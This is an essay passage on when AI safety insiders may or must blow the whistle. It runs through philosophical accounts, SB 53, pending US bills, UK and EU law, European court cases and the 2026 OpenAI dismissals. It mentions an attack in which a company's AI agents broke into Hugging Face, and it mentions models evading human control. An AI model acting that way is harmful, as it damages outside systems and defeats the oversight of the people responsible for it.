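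The argument is harder to apply to a private company than to a university or a government department, because managers decide what a tester's job is and could define it to exclude correcting published documents. Ceva and Mokrosinska partly answer this by holding that members of a society also owe each other well-functioning institutions, and that correction can serve ideals an institution doesn't yet meet. A company that publishes safety figures for other people to rely on has little reason to object if its staff take those figures seriously. But the theory doesn't specify how much of a rival's or an employer's commercial information a tester may reveal when correcting them.

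Some philosophers prefer to treat whistleblowing as a last resort. Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, call such views "extrema ratio" theories and contrast them with "deontic" theories, which treat whistleblowing as a duty. Ceva and Bocchiola think the two approaches can work together. That seems right, because a company can make internal reporting routine and still expect its staff to go to a newspaper only when internal reports fail.

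### When the people in charge are the problem

The requirement to exhaust internal routes makes sense if managers would fix the problem once they heard about it, but less sense if they caused it. *Exercise Resources (Hughes Obligatory)*, a teaching page on De George's conditions, applies them to Hughes Aircraft, an American military contractor. In the 1980s Margaret Goodearl, a supervisor there, objected that staff were passing microchips without the proper tests. Her managers pressured her to drop the matter, and she eventually helped federal investigators. In 1992 a jury convicted Hughes of conspiring to defraud the government. Each further report up the same chain of command would probably have given the people responsible more warning.

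The tester may also not have time to exhaust the internal routes, for example if her company plans to launch its next model on Friday and the board meets in three weeks. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, experts generally agree that people should report inside first unless someone is in immediate danger or the employer would get a chance to destroy evidence. Bok's exceptions are similar, and so is the softer wording in the Delft lesson. De George's wording also leaves some room, because he said that engineers may go public *if* they meet the conditions, which doesn't strictly rule out going public in other cases.

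Delmas (2014) argues in *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption* that citizens have a duty to report serious wrongdoing to state authorities only when those authorities can be relied on to act, and that otherwise they should tell the public directly. By the same reasoning, an employer that buries reports loses much of its claim to hear about problems first.

But insiders can easily misjudge their bosses. Suppose the tester assumes that her manager will bury the error and goes straight to a reporter. If she had gone to the manager first, she might have learned that the extra filter in the customer product blocks 175 of the 180 dangerous answers. The published figure would still be wrong, but the danger to the public would be much smaller than she thought, and the company might have corrected the document that week. It is reasonable to expect at least one internal report unless she has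 specific evidence, and not just a general distrust of executives, that reporting internally would be useless or dangerous. An email in which her manager tells someone to delete the logs would be such evidence.

### Whether motives matter

None of De George's five conditions mentions motive, although Ethics Sage, a blog on business ethics, reads him as saying that a whistleblower should have a moral one. There is good reason to leave motive out. Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, asks what he should say to someone who saved his life out of greed or revenge. "Thank you" seems a better answer than "never do it again". He also objects to writers who think that hoping for a reward spoils an act of whistleblowing. If rewards lead more people to report dangers, a rule against them keeps a few whistleblowers' motives pure but harms people who might have been saved. The European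 Union's whistleblower directive also treats motive as irrelevant to whether someone deserves protection.

Most whistleblowers seem to have mixed motives. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers it examined were partly morally motivated. The paper calls this result surprising and recommends healthy scepticism, though it says biased reporting is unlikely to explain it. "Partly" is also an easy standard to meet, since someone can care about the public and hate her manager at the same time.

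Motive can still matter as evidence. Bok points out that an official who expects to make a lot of money from a book about his agency may slant the story, perhaps without noticing. Suppose the tester had recently lost a promotion to the person who wrote the scoring program. That would be a reason to doubt any claim by her that he had faked the result on purpose, but not to doubt the 18%, which others can check. A grudge may also lead her to copy more than the counts and scoring program needed to correct the figure, such as her rival's private messages.

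### Whether she must expect to succeed

Nobody can reliably predict what a disclosure will do. A newspaper may ignore it, or the company may quietly fix the problem and deny that anyone influenced the decision. Requiring strong evidence of success is therefore very demanding, and it gives strange results when the stakes are high. Suppose going public has a 10% chance of getting a dangerous product withdrawn, and the product would otherwise kill 1,000 people. Going public would save 100 lives on average. But the insider would not have strong evidence of success, so De George would not say she had a duty to try. The Delft version has the same problem, because a 10% chance does not make success probable.

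It would be better to weigh the chance of success against the size of the harm and what the insider stands to lose. This is harder to apply than a simple threshold, and a worried insider can convince herself of almost any estimate. But it doesn't excuse silence about the worst dangers merely because they are hard to stop.

Bouville thinks success matters in a different way. The engineers of the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed in 1907, used a design beyond what anyone had proved safe. People blame them because the bridge fell, yet admire Columbus, who took a more reckless gamble and was lucky. Bouville concludes that a whistleblower who achieves nothing made the wrong decision, or a right decision that nobody would want to make. This confuses how well a decision turned out with how well the person decided. If the tester had good reason to expect that a regulator would act, she did not choose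 badly just because the regulator lost her email.

His objection to calling whistleblowing a duty is harder to answer. He invites readers to sell their houses and cars and send the money to starving people, which he says would save more lives than any whistleblower has. Almost nobody does this, so he thinks it is dishonest to say that insiders must sacrifice their careers to save others. But millions of people could give to famine relief, while only six can correct the tester's figure. Davis would also stress that the tester may have helped to produce it. These differences support a duty to accept some loss, but probably not ruin.

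Bouville adds that whistleblowing can't be both a duty and heroic, because heroes do more than duty requires. This seems too strict, since people admire a lifeguard who swims into dangerous surf even though it's her job.

### Whether safety researchers owe more

*Whistleblowing and the Bioethicist's Public Obligations* (2014) argues that bioethicists have a special duty to blow the whistle. Whistleblowing is usually a dilemma, in its account, because an employee has duties both to the public and to a private employer. A government employee doesn't face this dilemma in the same way, because her employer is the public. The article argues that bioethicists resemble government employees even when a private company pays them, because they have no obligation to defer to the judgement of people with private interests.

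Some AI safety researchers are hired to give an independent judgement on whether a model is safe, and the company can't also expect them to adjust that judgement to the launch schedule. But many safety researchers also build parts of the product, own shares in the company and have promised to protect its secrets, so this argument applies less well to them. They also have less institutional support than engineers. Bouville cites the code of an American engineering society that puts the public's health, safety and welfare first, but no licensing body can discipline an AI safety researcher who ignores such a rule.

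*Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), an article on De George's account, takes the opposite view, that engineers have the same responsibilities as any other employee in a relevantly similar position. On this view, the tester has a stronger duty than the company's accountant only because she found the error, understands it and can prove it. An accountant who had the same logs and understood them would have the same duty.

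The second view is more convincing for most cases. A car engineer whose crash tests contain the same kind of error is in the same position as the tester, because drivers rely on her results and can't repeat them. The duty is stronger when other people depend on someone's judgement and have no other way to check it. Safety researchers are in this position more often than most employees, especially when they test unreleased models. They therefore have a stronger duty to report problems inside the company, and to persist when managers ignore them. This duty doesn't oblige them to tell the public everything they know.

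### The tester's case under each account

Suppose the tester helped run the original tests, and the filter on the customer product lets through enough dangerous answers to count as a serious danger.

| Account | When she finds the error | After managers and the board refuse to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| De George | She should report it inside before considering anything public. | She may go public. She must do so only if strong evidence shows that this will prevent the harm. |
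| Bok | She should check her facts and report inside, unless there is no time or the company would silence her. | She may go public if she is fair to the people she accuses. |
| Davis | She has no duty to go public yet, because an honest mistake is not serious wrongdoing. | She must go public if her work still supports the false figure, even if nobody is likely to act. |
| Ceva and Bocchiola | She must report it inside as part of her job. | She still has a duty to seek a correction, possibly outside the company, unless stronger reasons count against it. |

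Once the company has refused, all four accounts can permit her to reveal the true rate. They disagree mainly about whether she must, and small changes to the case alter the answer. If she joined the company after the tests, Davis's argument for a duty largely stops applying, but the duty of office remains. If she is sure that nobody will act, De George releases her from any duty, while Davis does not. If the launch is on Friday, Bok lets her go outside the company before she has reached the board, but De George's stricter wording does not clearly permit this.

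## How serious and how certain the danger must be

De George argues that engineers may go public only about serious and considerable harm. Most American whistleblower statutes don't set a threshold of harm and instead protect only people who report illegal acts. An insider who reports a dangerous but lawful product may therefore have no protection, even if thousands of lives are at stake.

### Dangers that break no law

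Protecting only reports of illegal acts works reasonably well in old industries, where legislators have had decades of accidents to learn from when writing safety rules. AI has few such rules. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose staff find that a new model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to get around, misdescribes the tests in public and releases the model. After a disaster, a prosecutor might find a broad criminal law that fits these facts. But an employee who told a government agency beforehand could not be sure that anyone had broken a law, or therefore that she was protected from being fired.

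*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), which comments on an early draft of California's report on frontier AI policy, lists several older laws that protect people who report dangers. Federal employees are protected if they reasonably believe they are revealing a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Railway workers are protected if they report a "hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith, and Illinois extends a danger test to private employees in general. But most people who build the leading models work for private companies in California, so these three protections don't cover them.

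### The wording of the American tests

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees who have "reasonable cause to believe" that they are reporting a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. They may report to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, regards this as the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, it also says the main gap is that the section does not cover serious risks when no law has been broken.

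California partly filled that gap with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting that its work creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", if the employee has reasonable cause to believe this and the danger stems from a "catastrophic risk".

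The second phrase makes the test much narrower. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

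- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A model that taught terrorists to make conventional explosives could kill hundreds of people without meeting this definition. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labour law blog OnLabor, gives the example of chatbots that foster emotional dependence and contribute to psychotic episodes. The catastrophic-risk test would probably not protect an employee who reported that danger either.

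SB 53 also covers few people. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and Gantt thinks it is unclear who fits that description. An earlier version included contractors and unpaid advisers, though it set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. Covered employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. The tester who found the false 2% figure is probably covered, because her job is to assess such risks, but her colleague on the image generator, who came across the same logs in a shared folder, probably isn't.

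But SB 53 helps him indirectly. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The 2% figure may have been an honest mistake when the company published it. But if managers learn that the true rate is 18% and keep citing 2%, they will struggle to rely on that exception. They would then probably be breaking state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports that. Each new legal duty on AI companies extends older whistleblower laws in this way, because it gives insiders another violation to report.

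The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792, with House companion H.R.3460), a bill from Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues of both parties, would go further. It would protect people who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and does not specify how the harm must happen. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, at companies of any size, who report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people with authority inside the company. A separate clause covers security lapses that "could potentially allow" someone to steal state-of-the-art AI technology, with no minimum level of harm.

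American courts have already interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger", which comes from the law on federal employees. In the leading case, Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, lost her job after telling the *Washington Post* in 2003 that she had too few officers. A federal appeals court held in 2008 that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may come and how bad it would be. Chambers won her job back in 2011. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read the phrase as requiring a catastrophe.

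The other federal proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by the House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law or regulations related to AI, and leaves out the danger test. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the protection the same way. However, the draft also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the civil service statute, one of which contains the substantial-and-specific-danger test. A whistleblower's lawyer could argue that this lets everyone rely on the test. The company's lawyer would reply that those paragraphs concern only federal employees, so an insider would be unwise to risk her career on that argument.

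The sponsors' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) promised to turn leading state rules on whistleblowing into national standards, which fits the wider reading. But the draft would also bar states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. If courts applied that bar to SB 53, Californians might lose a narrow but explicit danger test and be left with an unclear one. However, the draft would also create federal duties on catastrophic risk, and insiders could report breaches of them.

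### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither federal proposal had become law by early December 2026. Members of Congress introduced both versions of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 and sent them to committee. Grassley's office announced in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the Senate committee's chairman in support. However, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no further action as of June 2026.

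That month Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the bill's negotiated text on 8 December. Negotiators worked from the version the committee had approved in June and the one the House had passed in July, so the final text would include the amendment only if one of those versions did or the negotiators added it. The committee's announcement doesn't mention the amendment.

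Obernolte and Trahan have introduced part of their draft separately as the FRONTIER Act. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), lists audits, incident reports and risk-management plans, but no protection for whistleblowers. The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

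### Amendments that campaigners want

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders, wants Congress to pass Grassley's bill with changes. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) set out its main objection to the danger test, which is to the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that an employer could cite any cosmetic response as a defence. No other federal whistleblower law contains the phrase, so lawyers would spend years working out what it means.

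They somewhat overstate the burden of proof. The bill protects someone who *reasonably believes* that the conduct is a violation, so the tester would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. Timing is a bigger problem. When she first emails her manager about the 400 timed-out runs, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it has not failed to respond appropriately. Read literally, the bill would not protect her first warning about a danger that breaks no law, even though companies should want exactly that kind of report. Congress could fix this by deleting the phrase.

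Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, since states have been legislating faster than Congress. Otherwise a researcher who reported a breach of SB 53 could rely on the federal act only if she could also show a federal violation or a danger.

Gitau and colleagues also propose closing a gap in the bill's protection of outside evaluators. A METR researcher may see that a company published only its favourable test results, but she works for METR and the company doesn't pay her. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, so it probably wouldn't stop the company from punishing her, for example by demanding that METR take her off the project. The proposal would protect anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public system or related safety information under a written agreement. It would also count a company as an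 employer if it can influence the evaluator's work through a contract, whether or not it pays.

Congress has made this kind of mistake before. After the Enron scandal, it protected people who reported fraud at listed companies, but the Labor Department read the law narrowly. According to Gitau and colleagues, the senators who wrote the protection later complained that over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases had failed, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law in 2010 to include subsidiaries.

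The Institute for Law & AI also favours a "substantial and specific" test and protection for outside testers. It wants a designated government office or hotline so that reports reach someone equipped to understand them. Bullock and Arnold, who work there, warned California against protecting danger reports only when a company had broken its own policies. Companies would then have a reason to write weaker policies, because if a company made no commitments, its employees' reports would not be protected.

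### The case for a narrower test

Researchers at AI companies often argue about whether a model is ready. Suppose one of them wants another month of testing, loses the argument and reports the launch to a regulator as a danger. If his manager later gives him a poor review for unrelated reasons, the company may have to defend itself against a retaliation claim. Under a wide test, any lost argument about safety could become a legal dispute, and managers might exclude the most argumentative researchers from these discussions.

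The word "specific" excludes some of these cases. Bullock and Arnold think fears of highly speculative future harms would probably stay unprotected under Grassley's bill. But this limit also excludes some insiders who are right. If a researcher thinks the model after her company's next one may escape human control, her fear is speculative until that model exists, and by then she may have little time to warn anybody.

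Officials may also receive more reports than they can read. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Its programme has kept running despite this, and has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to Bullock and Arnold. The SEC's rewards probably attract many of the weak tips, and none of the AI proposals offers a reward. But the SEC also has a large staff who understand securities, while few agencies could judge a dispute about how to test a language model.

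Trade secrets are the companies' strongest concern. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one of its engineers. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research, and details of dangerous capabilities might reach people who wanted to copy them. However, this argument is mainly about who receives a report and what it contains. Grassley's bill protects only reports made to officials or inside the company, so even with its broad danger test, it would not protect an engineer who took secrets to a competitor.

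### Therapists and lawyers

Other professions settled similar questions long before AI companies existed. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

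In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by the profession's standards should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The judges knew that therapists predict violence badly, but they considered unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". They also held that a reasonable judgement was not negligent merely because it proved wrong.

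The whistleblower statutes only protect people who choose to speak, whereas this ruling creates a duty, though only in a narrow kind of case. Four years later the same court refused to hold a county liable for failing to warn a neighbourhood about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child there and then did so. People who fear an AI disaster can almost never say who its victims will be.

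The American Bar Association's Rule 1.6(b)(1) lets a lawyer disclose confidential information when she reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". Until 2002 the rule covered only a client's crimes, and the death or injury had to be imminent. The association then dropped both requirements. AI campaigners want the same change, from reporting crimes to reporting dangers.

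"Reasonably certain" is also less strict than it sounds. Under the official comment on the rule, it covers a "present and substantial threat" of later harm. In the comment's example, a client has accidentally released toxic waste into a town's water supply. The lawyer may tell the authorities if there is a present and substantial risk that someone who drinks the water will develop a life-threatening disease. She doesn't need to know who will fall ill, although the waste here is already in the water.

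### A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths

Suppose the tester concludes that, if the company launches its next model with the same weak safeguards, there is a 1% chance that someone will use it within a year to make a biological weapon that kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Suppose also that the company runs a health chatbot whose wrong advice about doses is certain to kill ten users in separate incidents over the same year. The two dangers have the same expected harm.

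The table assumes that neither danger involves breaking any law and that the company has ignored her internal warnings. It uses the rules for therapists and lawyers by analogy, because neither set of rules applies to her.

| Test | 1% chance of 1,000 deaths | Ten certain deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Labor Code 1102.5 | Fails | Fails |
| SB 53 | Passes if a 1% risk is "material" | Fails, because ten is fewer than 50 and the harm is of the wrong kind |
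| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably passes, because the harm is grave and could come soon | Passes |
| Great American AI Act draft | Fails, unless the civil service paragraphs apply | Fails, unless the civil service paragraphs apply |
| *Tarasoff* | Fails, because nobody can identify the victims | Probably fails for the same reason |
| Rule 1.6(b)(1) | Probably fails | Passes |

SB 53 depends on how large the disaster would be, while Rule 1.6 depends on how likely the harm is. SB 53 can therefore cover an unlikely catastrophe that Rule 1.6 probably doesn't, but only Rule 1.6 covers ten deaths that are certain to happen.

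A rule based only on how likely the harm is gives stranger results as the stakes rise. If insiders could speak only when a disaster was more likely than not, they could report a 51% chance of one death but not a 49% chance of 1,000 deaths, which is 490 expected deaths. Such a rule would be likely to block warnings about large AI disasters, because a company would rarely release a model that its own staff thought would probably kill people.

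Expected harm also partly answers the worry about floods of reports. If officials received 100 independent reports like the tester's, they should expect about one of the disasters to happen, killing 1,000 people. If each investigation cost $1 million and only one in ten was good enough to prevent a disaster, officials would spend $100 million to save 100 lives on average, or $1 million per life. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when deciding which safety measures are worth their cost.

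But a rule based only on expected harm is too easy to satisfy. Anyone who claims a one-in-a-billion chance that a model will kill all eight billion people alive can report eight expected deaths, and nobody can check the claim. Even careful estimates are sensitive to errors in their assumptions. The tester might have reached 1% by assuming a 20% chance that a capable group tries to use the model, a 10% chance that it gets the help it needs, and a 50% chance that it then succeeds in making and releasing the weapon. If each of those figures is twice as high as it should be, the true chance is 0.125%, and expected deaths fall from 10 to 1.25.

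It therefore seems best to require a lower probability as the harm grows, but always to require specific evidence that the danger is real. Under the three questions from the Chambers case, a judge can accept a lower likelihood when the consequences are worse. The 160 dangerous answers in the logs count as specific evidence, but a general feeling that the technology is moving too fast would not be enough, even if the feared death toll were very large.

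### Reasonable belief and honest mistakes

In both California laws and both federal proposals, protection depends on what the insider reasonably believed, or had reasonable cause to believe, so she can keep it even if she was wrong. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) defines a reasonable belief as one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold in equivalent circumstances. This is stricter than Illinois's requirement of a "good faith belief", which someone could honestly hold on very poor evidence.

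Lawmakers protect honest mistakes because insiders usually see only part of the evidence and have no power to demand the rest. Suppose the tester is 80% sure that her managers knew about the false figure. If the law protected only accurate reports, she would face a one-in-five chance of losing her job with no remedy, and she might well stay silent even though she is probably right. A regulator can request the managers' emails and find out whether they knew. If she is mistaken, the company has to answer some questions, which is usually a much smaller harm than leaving a real danger in place. This reasoning is weaker when she tells the public, because a newspaper story can damage a company and its staff before anyone has checked it.

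She also doesn't have to believe that the disaster will happen. In the 1% example, she needs good grounds for thinking the danger is substantial, and a year without an attack would not show that she was wrong.

The standard does require her to check some facts. In cases about federal employees, courts consider what a disinterested observer would conclude from the facts "known to and readily ascertainable by the employee". If the tester could have found out in ten minutes that the customer product's extra filter blocks nearly all the dangerous answers, but didn't look, her belief that the public was in danger might not be reasonable. If the company had refused to let her see the filter's results, she could reasonably rely on the logs she had. An insider who knows her report is false has no reasonable belief in the danger she describes, and none of these laws would protect her.

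## Who may be told: managers, regulators, evaluators and the press

Whistleblowing laws in Britain and the European Union use graduated disclosure, under which an insider needs little justification to tell her employer but much more to tell a reporter. They do so because a mistaken report does more damage in a newspaper than in a manager's office.

### The British Act

Parliament passed the Public Interest Disclosure Act in 1998, after inquiries into several disasters found that staff had known of the danger. Before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people, employees had warned managers several times about ships sailing with their bow doors open.

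The Act protects a worker who reasonably believes that revealing her information is in the public interest, and that the information tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to someone's health or safety, or one of a few other wrongs. It therefore covers dangers that break no law, as most American statutes do not. What else she must show depends on whom she tells:

1. To tell her employer, she needs nothing more.
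2. To tell a regulator on the government's list, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that regulator's field. Members of the House of Commons are on the list for every subject.
3. To tell anyone else, such as a reporter, she must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must be making a reasonable choice in the circumstances. She must also have told her employer or a regulator already, or reasonably expect her employer to punish her for doing so. If no listed regulator covers the matter, it is enough that she reasonably expects her employer to hide or destroy the evidence.

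If the wrong is exceptionally serious, she can tell an outsider without meeting the last of these requirements. Employment tribunals then look especially closely at whom she told.

Suppose the tester works in London. Her rerun of the 400 requests gives her good grounds to believe the true rate is about 18%. If her manager left the 2% figure in place for a month, she could probably defend going to a newspaper, though a tribunal might ask why she hadn't tried a regulator first. Her non-disclosure agreement would not help the company, because the Act voids any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure.

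### Going public under the EU directive

The European Union's whistleblower directive sets no stricter test for telling an authority than for telling an employer, but Article 15 adds conditions for going public.

An insider can go public if she has reported to an authority, whether or not she told her employer first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. Reporting only to her employer isn't enough. Authorities normally have three months to tell her what they have done, or six in justified cases.

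She can also go public without waiting if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, as in an emergency or when the damage would be irreversible. The same applies if reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because officials are colluding with the company.

If the tester's company plans to launch its next model on Friday, the model would be on sale for most of a three-month wait. To avoid the wait, she would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger, and a court might doubt that the exception applied if the filter in the customer product turned out to block most of the dangerous answers.

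Neither law has a separate category for independent safety groups such as METR. In Britain, METR falls into the third category with newspapers, although a tribunal would probably consider it a more reasonable choice than some journalists. A recital to the directive includes telling the media or "civil society organisations" among its examples of making information public.

### The AI Act and the AI Office's reporting tool

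Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has extended the directive's protection to people who report breaches of that Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who have worked with a model's provider can use it to send documents in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. For the tool's first eight months, people who used it to report only a breach of the AI Act could not count on the directive's protection.

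Article 87 covers only breaches of the Act, but the Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons. The tester could report that her company had assessed such a risk with a scoring program that counted timed-out runs as refusals.

Geography is a bigger obstacle, because EU directives take effect through the national laws of member states. A tester in San Francisco can send the AI Office her evidence, but she would struggle to use French or Irish employment law to challenge a dismissal in California.

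### Guja and Halet

People in the 46 Council of Europe countries, including Britain, can also rely on the right to free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights set out how that right applies to whistleblowers in *Guja v. Moldova* (2008).

Iacob Guja ran the press office of Moldova's Prosecutor General. In 2003 he gave a newspaper two letters suggesting that politicians had interfered in a case against police officers, and he lost his job. The court ruled for him after asking six questions:

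1. Did he have another effective way to report the problem?
2. How much did the public need to know the information?
3. Was it authentic?
4. Did the damage to his employer outweigh the public's interest?
5. Did he act in good faith?
6. How severe was the penalty, and would it frighten others into silence?

On the first question, the judges noted that the Prosecutor General had done nothing about the letters for about six months.

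*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) applied these criteria to a leak from a private company whose conduct was legal. Raphaël Halet worked for the accounting firm PwC and gave a journalist 16 documents, mostly tax returns, that showed how multinational companies reduced their taxes in Luxembourg. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. A smaller panel of the European court upheld the fine in 2021, but the Grand Chamber reversed that decision by twelve votes to five.

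The Grand Chamber kept the six criteria but explained several of them differently. It held that information about lawful but reprehensible conduct, or even about a practice whose harm people still dispute, can be in the public interest, though the case for disclosing it is weaker than for disclosing a crime. A whistleblower whose information proves wrong can keep her protection if she checked it carefully. Judges must count the damage to clients and other outsiders as well as to the employer. An insider may go directly to the press when her complaint concerns her employer's ordinary business, because managers are unlikely to treat their own business model as misconduct.

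An AI engineer who thinks her company is reckless to build more capable models at all is complaining about what the company exists to do, so an internal hotline can't do much for her. She would still have to show that the public gained more from the documents she disclosed than others lost.

Nobody can be sure how judges will weigh the six criteria. Halet handed over his documents in 2012 and won more than ten years later. Article 15 is more rigid, but an insider can at least check most of its conditions before she speaks.

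### The Right to Warn letter

American insiders had neither kind of protection when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published their open letter on 4 June 2024. They asked companies to adopt a form of graduated disclosure voluntarily. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, a blog post about the company's disputes that summer, reprints the letter's four principles. Companies would promise:

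1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or take away vested pay because of such criticism;
2. to provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
3. to let staff raise concerns with those three recipients and the public, as long as trade secrets stay protected; and
4. not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

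The signatories accepted that insiders should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but wanted them to remain free to tell the public if there is none.

Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected that this would give safety staff "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He pointed out that leading companies let employees talk openly about the risk of catastrophe on the understanding that they kept confidential information secret. He thought safety researchers would lose the trust that allowed this openness if they broke that understanding. Mowshowitz found the first three principles uncontroversial but thought the fourth was a lot to ask.

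"Carte blanche" is too strong, since a company could require staff to use internal and official routes first by creating good ones. But the letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If the employee decides, Achiam's worry is justified. The letter also covers any "risk-related" information, whereas the British Act and Article 15 each require more before someone goes public.

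The table compares the conditions for passing on confidential information.

| Recipient | British Act | EU directive | Right to Warn letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or board | Reasonable belief that the information shows a listed wrong | Reasonable grounds to believe that it is true and shows a breach | A concern about risk |
| Regulator | Also a reasonable belief that it is substantially true | Same as for the employer | Same as for the board |
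| Independent safety group | Same rules as for the press | Same rules as for the press | Same as for the board |
| Press | An earlier report or a good reason for skipping it, and a reasonable choice overall | Failed official report, imminent danger, or no safe and effective official route | Other processes have failed, or no adequate process exists |

The letter differs from the two laws most in its treatment of safety groups, which it lists alongside boards and regulators. Two years later, OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute that was partly about such groups.

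### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the July 2026 attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its records of the attack for six days, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed all three. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they were alleged to have shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, which OpenAI did not name. It also cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

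On 8 October the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to three of the company's oversight groups. Each also posted a separate account on X.

Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. He said the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him which messages were at fault or put anything in writing. Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes his response, "Talking to METR was my job." According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

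Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep their models' written reasoning clear enough for people to monitor. He said he had coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he recalls being told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied sharing any.

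Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department hadn't. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

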